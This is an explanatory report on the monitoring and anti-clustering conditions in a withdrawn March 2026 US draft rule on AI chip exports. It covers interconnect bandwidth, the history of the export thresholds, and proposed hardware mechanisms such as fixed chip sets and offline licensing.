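# Monitoring and anti-clustering software conditions in the March 2026 US draft rule on AI chip exports

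## What the two conditions were, and the chips and rules they concerned

In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to any country. Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have been exempt from needing a license on two conditions. Under the monitoring condition, the exporter, such as Nvidia or Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), would have to monitor the chips. Under the anti-clustering condition, the recipient would have to agree to use software that stopped the chips from joining with others to form a "cluster". Alper and Nellis, who saw the document for Reuters, described both conditions on March 5, 2026. The department withdrew the draft on March 13, as Freifeld reported, also for Reuters, and never published the text.

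The Reuters account describes the two conditions in one sentence, without explaining what the exporter would have had to watch for or how many chips make a cluster. The conditions' possible meanings depend on how AI chips work together and how US export law treats a sale.

### AI chips, racks and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. People in the industry also call it an "accelerator" or "GPU" (graphics processing unit), since the type grew out of chips for rendering images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end chips of the kind used in data centers. Export law goes by performance instead and covers a slightly different set of chips. When the US tightened its controls in October 2023, it also covered certain consumer graphics cards, according to *Technology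 to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Each Nvidia GB300 GPU, for example, has 288 gigabytes of memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts its power draw at 1.4 kilowatts for the GPU alone and 2.12 kilowatts all-in, so a thousand would need a little over two megawatts. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack combines 72 of these GPUs with 36 general-purpose processors. Thirteen racks hold 936 GPUs and fourteen hold 1,008, so the exemption would have covered at most thirteen full racks.

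Chips exchange data over links called the interconnect, which come in two kinds. Inside the rack, Nvidia's NVLink connects every GPU to every other. Nvidia describes this as the "scale-up" network, which lets the GPUs behave as one engine. A "scale-out" network, either InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet, connects the racks and can join thousands or hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Connections inside the rack are much faster than those leaving it. Nvidia advertises 130 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for the whole rack, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. That figure counts both directions, so each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbors in the rack. For traffic that leaves the rack, each GPU has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so this equals 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth of the speed inside the rack.

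Delay grows with distance as well. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, built by Meta to train its Llama 4 models, that can span several data center buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks in the same zone of a building was 7 times as long as the delay between two GPUs in the same rack. It was 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. The extra time comes mostly from longer cables and the additional switches that the data must pass through.

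A cluster is a group of AI chips linked by fast connections so that they can work on one job, but how large the group must be is less clear. Alper and Nellis, in Reuters, say the industry uses the word for large groups of chips. Sastry and colleagues set no minimum and count any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A single GB300 rack is a cluster by their definition but may be too small to count by the Reuters one. The difference matters because software that separated every chip would disable the rack's main feature, while software that separated only racks would leave 72 GPUs working together at full speed. The number of GPUs that NVLink joins is also growing. It was 8 in Nvidia's previous generation and is 72 in the GB300, and the company's roadmap goes up to 1,152, which is more than the draft's whole allowance for a small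 installation.

### Why training needs fast links

Large models need more memory than a single chip has, and training them on one chip would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through both limits. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training needs roughly four to ten times as much, since the chips must also hold intermediate results and a record of past adjustments. That is 800 gigabytes to 2 terabytes, or the memory of three to seven GB300 GPUs. The paper also estimates that training a model of just 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would keep one mid-range data center chip busy for more than three years. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would make it practical to train a frontier model on one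 chip.

So developers divide the work. The simplest way to do it is data parallelism, in which every chip trains the same model on different text:

1. Each chip holds a full copy of the model and takes its own share of a batch of text.
2. It runs that share through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient: a number for every parameter that indicates how to change it to make the error smaller.
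3. The chips pool their gradients. The usual operation for this, AllReduce, combines the gradients from all the chips and hands the result back to each of them.
4. Every chip makes the same update to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

No chip can finish its update until the pooling is complete, so a few slow chips or links delay all the others.

The amount of data is easy to work out. There is one gradient value for each parameter, so the gradient is about as large as the model. In a common version of AllReduce the chips form a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are chips. The pieces travel around the ring twice, once so that the chips can add them up and once so that every chip gets the totals. With *p* chips and a gradient of *M* bytes, each chip sends *p* − 1 pieces of size *M*/*p* on each circuit:

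data sent per chip = 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

Avesani and colleagues consider a small model with 128 million parameters, trained on eight chips. Each chip processes 65,536 tokens, and then all eight synchronize a 256-megabyte gradient. By the formula, each chip sends 448 megabytes per update.

A model of 10 billion parameters still fits on one GB300. Its gradient is 20 gigabytes, and in a large group each chip sends close to 40 gigabytes per update. That takes about 0.04 seconds at the peak speed of NVLink. Over the network between racks it takes 0.4 seconds, which a developer can partly hide by letting the chips compute while they send. Over an ordinary internet connection of one gigabit per second it takes more than five minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. Joint training is still possible over a slow link, but it leaves expensive chips idle for most of the day unless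 the developer finds a method that needs less communication.

Other ways of dividing the work put different demands on the links. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next chip. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations inside a single layer and have to synchronize several times per layer. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight chips must combine about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds during the first half of each step. Only very fast local links can keep up. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack and run pipeline and data parallelism across the slower network. Si and colleagues describe the same arrangement at Meta, where more than 100,000 GPUs may have to synchronize.

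### Licenses, exceptions and exempted products

US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act gives the President authority over these exports and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of it, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

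An exporter first looks up its product in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The most advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which BIS simplified in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The exporter then checks whether that entry requires a license for the destination and the customer. Since November 2023, the license requirement has applied to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company is located, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

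If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies and BIS decides under a published review policy, which can range from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The system's weak spot is that a license applies to a sale. CNAS observes that neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has left the country. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The monitoring condition was aimed at what happens to chips after the sale.

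The March draft would also have required licenses for more sales. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a license requirement that applied worldwide. Even a university abroad that wanted a few racks would have needed BIS's approval or an exemption. Commerce meant the draft to replace the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, an earlier attempt at global controls. It had told its enforcement staff in May 2025 to ignore that rule, but GAO found a year later that the rule had not been rescinded.

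The EAR have a standard device for such cases, the license exception, which *Part 740* of the regulations defines as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a license. The exporter ordinarily judges for itself whether the sale meets the conditions, without waiting for a decision. It enters the exception's code on its export filing and keeps records. By using the exception it certifies that it has met the terms, so a false claim is a violation. BIS can change, suspend or revoke any exception without notice, stop a shipment, and order back goods that are already on the way.

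Export rules have long included exceptions based on the size of a purchase. One of the oldest, for shipments of limited value, covers eligible goods bound for certain countries, as long as the total value of goods under the same entry in the same order stays below a set amount. It resembles a limit of 1,000 chips, but the seller has no further obligations under it once the goods have arrived.

A product exemption, unlike a license exception, would remove a type of chip from the control entry because of how its maker built it. In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of large AI models of concern, and added, in a passage that CNAS quotes, that "such items could then be exempted from these ECCNs". An exempted chip would need no license under that entry, whoever bought it, and the seller would have no conditions to certify. Under a license exception, the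 chip remains controlled and only the particular transaction needs no license, so a buyer who wants to resell the chip abroad has to check the rules again.

Reuters used the word "exemption" for the March draft and did not name a legal form. The conditions look much more like those of a license exception, since they concern what the exporter and the recipient do, not how the chip is made. If so, the exporter would have had to vouch for its own monitoring and the recipient's promise about software, both of which depend partly on future conduct.

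### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The hardware that BIS asked about in 2023 is a kind that researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms. CNAS defines these as secure components in AI chips or related equipment that help carry out policy, for instance by restricting how someone uses a chip or confirming that the user has followed the rules. Everyday devices already contain such components. An iPhone uses them to block unauthorized apps, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS lists three examples for AI chips. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and its response time would show that it could not be in, say, China. It could need a license that it uses up as it computes. Or it could exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of other chips, which is the idea behind the fixed set design.

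*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) sorts twenty of these mechanisms by function. Monitoring detects what people are using computing power for, for instance through a cloud company's billing records or a data center's electricity meter. Verification establishes whether a claim about compliance is true, for example through an inspection or a signed report from the chip on the software it is running. Enforcement constrains or penalizes people who break the rules, and the paper classes limits on links between chips as enforcement.

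The categories describe how a device is used more than the device itself. Ansari counts location tracking as monitoring, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats the same location reports as evidence an owner could use to show that its chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer, which is verification.

The March draft paired monitoring by the exporter with a form of enforcement, since the recipient's software was supposed to block links between chips, not just report them. For installations of fewer than 1,000 chips, Alper and Nellis mention no way for Nvidia or BIS to verify that a recipient had installed the software and left it running, such as an inspection or a signed report from the chips.

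## From limits on chip bandwidth to a proposed limit on cluster size, 2022 to 2023

US controls on AI chips have covered the links between chips from the start. In October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 for these chips, with one threshold for how fast a chip computes and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The rule required a license for exports to China and set a presumption of denial for most license applications.

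### The 2022 threshold and the chips built to avoid it

A chip came under the entry only if it performed at least 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second, according to *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022). Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, added that BIS had drawn the rule narrowly to limit its effect on trade. BIS now calls the product of speed and bit length total processing performance (TPP), which is 4,800 for this threshold (300 × 16).

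Because a chip had to meet both thresholds to be controlled, chipmakers could avoid the controls by slowing the links and keeping the computing power. Nvidia did so within weeks. Its A100, then a standard chip for training, exchanges data over NVLink at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the bandwidth threshold. For China, Nvidia introduced the A800, which runs at 400. The newer H100 runs at 900, and its Chinese version, the H800, also runs at 400. Both Chinese versions kept the full 16-bit computing speed of the originals.

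The 2022 rule also limited the size of whole systems. Exporters needed a license for chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer capable of at least 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> 64-bit operations per second) within a specified physical volume. At Nvidia's peak figures, about 5,100 A100s or 1,500 H100s reach that speed. The chips did not enforce this limit, so exporters had to find out what the customer was building. Kendler advised anyone who knew that a machine was fast enough but didn't know its floor space to ask BIS. A year later, BIS asked the public whether its definition of a supercomputer would cover more and more commercial data centers.

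### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth threshold

By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips not covered by the entry were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it covered. Its new rule removed interconnect bandwidth from the entry and added a measure called performance density, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license regardless of its interconnect bandwidth.

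Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. BIS added it so that buyers could not get around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. Any data center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls in the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more. If a maker split the A100 design (TPP of 4,992, area of 826 square millimeters) into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0, so both would need a license.

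| Nvidia chip | TPP | NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | Controlled by the 2022 thresholds | Controlled by the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Under the 2023 thresholds, Nvidia had to cut computing power steeply in the H20, its next chip for China, but could give it links as fast as the H100's. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, the running of models after training. Inference depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its own memory, which the 2023 thresholds did not measure. When BIS opened case-by-case review for China in January 2026, it again set a bandwidth threshold, this time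 for memory. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### What DeepSeek did with H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the work in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading American models of the time.

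Communication was still a serious problem. V3 consists partly of many small specialized networks spread over different servers, and each token has to travel to the chips that hold the networks that process it. Without optimization, this would have taken about as much time as the computing. DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, sent each token to at most four servers, and scheduled the work so that chips computed while data was in transit. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor groups in each chip, about 15 percent, to manage communication instead of calculating.

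DeepSeek therefore needed engineering effort and some computing time to cope with the slower links, though an H100 cluster would have needed part of that effort too. DeepSeek still trained a leading model. This is limited evidence about the effect of limits on clusters, because Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server of eight chips, by a little over half. Each chip still had an ordinary network connection of 400 gigabits per second to other servers, and nothing restricted the number of servers in a cluster.

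### BIS's example of 256 chips

The October 2023 request for hardware ideas, with its offer of a product exemption, was question 2 in section D of the rule. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from limiting individual chips to limiting groups of them, and asked for ways to stop buyers from using controlled chips "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items". BIS's press release listed the other subjects on which it wanted comments, but not this one.

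BIS gave the example of a product containing a set of up to 256 AI accelerators, together with ordinary processors and network cards. Data could move quickly within the set, but between the set and anything outside it, data could move at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Capping one direction is enough to obstruct joint training, because every participant has to both send and receive data.

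To enforce the boundary, BIS suggested cryptographic signatures:

1. Each device in the set holds a private key inside a tamperproof root of trust, where the owner cannot read or copy it.
2. The device uses the key to sign messages to the other devices.
3. The others check the signature, which they can do without knowing the private key, and so confirm that the sender belongs to the set.

A device would presumably refuse a fast connection to anything that failed the check, so an owner could not enlarge the set by plugging in another rack. The scheme would not require the chips to report to Nvidia or BIS, but it would depend on the root of trust withstanding tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time. BIS asked for specific proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, along with the time and cost of bringing them to market and the likely demand. It also invited other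 hardware-based ideas.

The 256 chips share the cap, so each gets about 4 megabytes (31 megabits) per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. Without the cap, 256 chips with network links of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second would have 12,800 gigabytes per second between them, which is 12,800 times what the cap allows.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradient is 140 gigabytes. Sending it out of the set takes 140 seconds under the cap and about a hundredth of a second without it. Two sets that pool their gradients by ring AllReduce each send exactly that amount:

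2 × (2 − 1)/2 × 140 = 140 gigabytes

With ten sets the figure rises to 252 gigabytes, and the wait to more than four minutes.

How much that matters depends on how long the chips compute between updates. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a batch of 4 million tokens requires about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A set of 256 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would finish the batch in about 17 seconds. Two sets could each do half of it in 8 seconds but would then need 140 seconds to exchange gradients, so the pair would take about nine times as long as one set alone. If the chips cannot compute while they send, the second set saves time only when the batch exceeds about 67 million tokens. Beyond some size, however, larger batches do little to speed up learning.

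Splitting the model's layers between two sets would not solve the problem either. In a typical model of this size, each layer passes 8,192 numbers per token to the next. For the same batch, that is about 65 gigabytes, which would take 65 seconds to send under the cap. Larger batches would take longer. Training methods designed to communicate rarely would serve developers better, and they weaken the case for any cap of this kind.

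Other uses fit easily under the cap. The 14.8 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek trained V3 come to about 59 terabytes at four bytes per token, which would take less than 17 hours to load into the set at 1 gigabyte per second. When the chips are serving users, the same rate allows 250 million tokens per second, far more than 256 such chips can produce.

BIS said that the approach would still allow training at "a small or medium scale", but a cluster of 256 chips is substantial. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 256 H800s would have done the work of training V3 in about 15 months, so the cap would have slowed a patient developer but not stopped it. Newer chips would shorten that time, because the example limited the number of accelerators and not their combined TPP.

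Models for narrower purposes need fewer chips still. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) estimated that a cutting-edge general model needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, while specialized models, such as those that predict protein sequences or guide robots, need tens to hundreds. BIS's list of military concerns included automatic target recognition, and a set of 256 chips could probably have trained such a system without sending data outside the set.

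### How industry and advocates replied

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline for comments from December 18, 2023, to January 17, 2024. By mid-February it had recorded 41 comments on the rule.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, answered question 2 with a short "cautionary note". It warned that the damage would go well beyond the cost of designing the mechanism, because foreign customers would avoid American chips out of concern for privacy or fear of US government surveillance. It also considered such mechanisms highly unlikely to be able to track semiconductors, of which the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

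The association's objection about tracking does not apply to BIS's example, which concerned high-end accelerators and did not involve following their location. Its concern about losing customers is more plausible. A buyer cannot easily confirm that a sealed component does only what its maker says, and elsewhere in its comment the association described foreign customers who were already choosing non-American parts to avoid future export controls. But it did not estimate the sales at risk or provide the technical proposals, costs or timelines that BIS had requested.

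The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, was in favor. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, argued that smuggling had shown the limits of ordinary export controls, and that hardware, unlike rules based on countries, could distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. They believed that leading chips already had most of the necessary security components, so the cost to manufacturers would be modest.

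As evidence, Chaudhry and Klein described a demonstration with Mithril Security, a startup. The owner of an AI model could lease it to someone else while keeping its parameters hidden, measuring how much the borrower used it, and retaining the ability to shut it off. The demonstration ran on Intel general-purpose processors, and Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that its speed and some hardware attacks were obstacles to real use. It did not limit links between chips. They only sketched a way to do that, in which hardware would need remote approval to run if it detected that it was part of a cluster of a certain size or speed. Such a system would be more flexible than a fixed group of 256 chips. It would also give an outside authority a continuing role in the customer's data center, which is close to what the chipmakers said their customers feared.

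Two other trade groups did not address question 2, but their comments raised problems that the March 2026 draft would also have faced. The Software & Information Industry Association (2024), answering a question about cloud computing, wrote that cloud providers generally cannot see what models their customers are developing, because customers encrypt their data and keep their training methods secret. A chipmaker that has sold its chips outright would see no more than a cloud provider does, unless the chips or their software sent data back to it.

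The other difficulty was how to administer an exemption. The October 2023 rule had created a license exception for less powerful chips, called Notified Advanced Computing. To use it for China, an exporter had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it could ship. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) called this "a slimmed-down license". Because customers often order a few samples before deciding on a larger purchase, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked what quantity exporters should put on the form, and whether they should estimate six months of shipments or two years. A limit of 1,000 chips would raise the same question, and the answer would matter more.

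BIS did not adopt its own example in the rules that followed. In April 2024 it corrected errors in the October rule and clarified parts of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 targeted what BIS called "large clusters" of advanced chips, but relied on wider license requirements to control them. Outside the government, the research organization RAND answered the request with a more detailed design in 2024.

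## Designs for limiting clusters in hardware, 2024 to 2026

RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, on January 18, 2024, the day after BIS stopped taking comments. Its subtitle repeats BIS's question about exempting products from ECCN 3A090 and from 4A090, the entry for computers that contain 3A090 chips. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit the use of high-performance American chips. One, the fixed set, slows traffic between a group of chips and everything outside the group. The other, offline licensing, stops or slows a chip when its owner runs out of permission to use it.

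### How a fixed set would work

Researchers also call a fixed set a pod, and BIS's 256-chip product would have been one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Aidan O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues wrote after a workshop in August 2024, outlines the scheme:

1. Someone, presumably the manufacturer, assembles the chips into a pod and authorizes each one to connect only with the others.
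2. A root of trust guards these connections against tampering.
3. The chips run tests for unauthorized changes, such as an extra chip in the pod or altered firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.
4. If the tests find such a change, the chips stop working.

The customer cannot change the membership, which makes the rule simple but rigid. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. The chips would check one another's identities, as in BIS's example, but each would also have a limit on how many others it could communicate with. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, could change that limit. If that party lowered it, the chips would slow or cut their connections the next time they checked the limit. CNAS describes a similar design in which the exporter updates the limits, so that one policy would not be fixed for a whole generation of hardware.

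A cap on cluster size has to apply to the group as a whole, because limiting each chip's number of partners does not limit the size of the group. In the ring version of AllReduce, for example, each chip sends data to one neighbor and receives it from another, so a chip in a ring of 10,000 needs only two partners. A cap of 256 would require every chip in the group to hold the same list of 256 identities and refuse fast connections to anything not on it.

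Sastry and colleagues made the policy case for such limits. Ordinary export controls deny chips to whole countries and organizations, including many users with harmless purposes. A limit on networking would let those users have the chips but stop them from combining thousands of them for training. The limit would still apply if the chips reached the wrong buyer.

A hardware limit on clustering is more targeted than refusing the sale, but it restricts the scale of computing whatever the purpose. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanism can tell "good AI" from "bad AI", and that a limit could accidentally affect other workloads. They recommend leaving consumers unaffected, which should be easy for gamers, who have no use for large numbers of linked GPUs. It would be harder to avoid restricting a climate simulation that needs thousands of linked chips. They call technical enforcement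 "highly speculative" and leave the choice of a bandwidth limit to further research.

### Where the limit could sit

The software that manages a cluster gives the best view of it, since it already shows operators how everything is connected. O'Gara and colleagues consider it perhaps the easiest option when the owner cooperates, but an uncooperative owner might be able to tamper with it cheaply. Data centers also lay out their networks differently and buy equipment from different suppliers, each with its own management tools, so one program might not work everywhere.

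Hardware is harder to alter but has access to less information. A server's main processor can detect the network cards attached to it but may have no information about the rest of the cluster. Network cards and switches can detect only the devices connected directly to them. For instance, a switch could count the cables plugged into it but could not detect whether the switch at the far end of a cable connects to 8 chips or 8,000.

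Encrypting everything that AI chips send could solve this problem, because a chip without the right key could not use the data it received. Whoever issued the keys could then limit the size of the group without knowing how the owner had laid out the network. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues thought the NVLink ports would probably need them too. They thought later chips might have this hardware anyway, because it also protects customers' models from theft. Chips without it could instead challenge one another at random intervals to prove their identities, but this would be less secure.

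*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also discusses using encryption to form clusters, and the possibility of adapting the network card to do this. As Ansari describes it, the design centers on a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which monitors all instructions and data passing in and out of the AI chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. Routing all traffic through this processor could slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published figure for the slowdown.

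*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the limit in networking equipment outside the chips. The equipment would have a physical switch with two settings, for example 1 megabit and 400 gigabits per second, so an inspector could see which one the owner had chosen. The low setting is 8,000 times slower than BIS's cap of 1 gigabyte per second. Sending the 140-gigabyte gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 13 days at the low setting, compared with 140 seconds at BIS's cap.

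Such a slow link would also hinder permitted uses. Under the paper's proposal, prompts and answers should pass in and out of a pod quickly. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, which might be too few for a large pod with many users. Loading the 140-gigabyte model over the link would take 13 days, so the owner would have to bring it in on a disk or use the fast setting while loading it. An inspector sees the setting only during a visit, so the design would need frequent inspections or a way to seal the switch.

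### Attestation and replacement chips

Checking from a distance would require remote attestation, in which a chip reports on itself in a form that others can trust. The H100 has a basic version. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the GPU during manufacturing, and at startup the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can then measure the firmware it has loaded and sign the result with its private key.

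A report of this kind describes one chip, but a regulator checking a fixed set would need to know about the whole group. O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of a complete pod as an open question. They also ask how to securely identify the different kinds of devices in a cluster and combine their reports.

Failed chips are another difficulty. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a pod of 256 would lose about 13, or roughly one a month. A strictly fixed set could not accept replacements, so it would shrink until the owner replaced the whole pod. The manufacturer could build in spares that stayed inactive until another chip failed, or a trusted party could sign a new list of members that replaced the failed chip with a new one. A secure way to update the list would make the design much more practical, but anyone who gained control of the updates could use them to enlarge the pod.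 O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether designers can allow such changes without making the limit easy to bypass.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing limits how much work a chip does, regardless of how many others it works with. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, developed a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. A license is a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. It also has a number of its own, and the regulator signs it with a private key. The chip uses it as follows:

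1. At startup, the chip verifies its firmware and looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the license, that the license names this chip, and that its number is higher than that of any license used before.
3. It records the number, so that the owner cannot use the license again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it refuses to compute.

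Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An H100, which runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, would use it up in about a week. The owner of 1,000 chips would need more than 50,000 such licenses a year, though software could request and install most of them automatically.

The chip's memory may be a tighter constraint. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in the same kind of tamper-resistant memory that stores the oldest permitted firmware version, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare there. If each license used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at one license a week. Licenses that each allowed more use would make the memory last longer, but they would also let a smuggled chip run longer before it stopped.

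The scheme is "offline" because the chip does not have to connect to the regulator. An owner could email the regulator a list of chip identities and load the licenses by hand. The regulator would see the information on the application form but not what the chips were computing. Petrie would allow chipmakers to distribute licenses but not to decide who gets them, because chipmakers might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity.

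RAND's version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping it, according to Ansari. A thousand unlicensed chips would do the work of ten licensed ones. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock processor features.

Licensing could help enforce a limit on clusters, but it does not limit them by itself, since 10,000 licensed chips could still train a model together. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current license. If the firmware contained a cap on connections, an owner who refused to install the latest version would eventually be unable to use the chip.

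Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months, and a more robust version six months. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has the most important features needed for this design. It verifies its firmware, refuses older versions, and has some memory that is hard to alter. CNAS estimated that a design with adequate hardware security would take longer, 18 months to 4 years. The estimates differ largely because they assume different attackers. Petrie's version would make a chip hard to misuse through software, but would remain open to physical attack.

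### Weaknesses and readiness

All of these designs have to work on equipment held by the people they restrict. Ansari divides the likely attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly exploit software flaws, which existing protections can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips. Governments with specialized laboratories could take chips apart, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. A more serious threat from governments is a weakness inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

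The security features already in Nvidia's chips were meant for cloud computing. RAND warned, in a passage that Ansari quotes, that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari considers imperfect protection sufficient if cheating costs companies and well-funded groups more than complying, and if cheating by governments leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

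This reasoning suits offline licensing better than cluster limits. To use a thousand unlicensed chips, an attacker has to defeat the licensing mechanism on all thousand. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to connect groups that a cluster limit is supposed to keep separate. A fixed set would therefore need stronger protection on each device.

A developer could also get around a fixed set without tampering, by using training methods that need less communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by two orders of magnitude, with comparable results. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to Ansari, and one run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Under BIS's cap, two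 fixed sets would need 20 seconds to exchange a 20-gigabyte gradient for a model of that size, which is less than 1 percent of the 38 minutes between synchronizations.

At 1 megabit per second the exchange would take almost two days, so a lower cap could still obstruct this kind of training, but it would also obstruct the loading of models and data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends fixed sets only together with mechanisms that track or limit total computing over time, such as license meters.

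Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates the feasibility of each mechanism from the research published since 2022. Four of the ratings bear directly on these designs:

| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size in outside infrastructure | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Remote attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
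| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype |
| Limits on networking built into chips | Speculative | A concept with no clear path to implementation |

Ansari's ratings suggest that a rule written in March 2026 could not have relied on chips with a built-in cluster limit. NVLink could already provide the fast connections within a fixed set of chips, but Ansari found that the enforced restriction on outside connections did not yet exist. However, Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and a review of published research would miss any unannounced work at Nvidia or AMD. By CNAS's January 2024 estimate, chipmakers who started then would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. Ansari adds about four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

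Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. BIS's figure of 1 gigabyte per second and the 1 megabit per second proposed for treaty verification were both examples. The right limit depends on the size of the model, the training method, and how long a developer is willing to wait, all of which can change during a chip's life. This is a good reason to make the limit adjustable, but whoever adjusts it would still need an analysis of where to set it.

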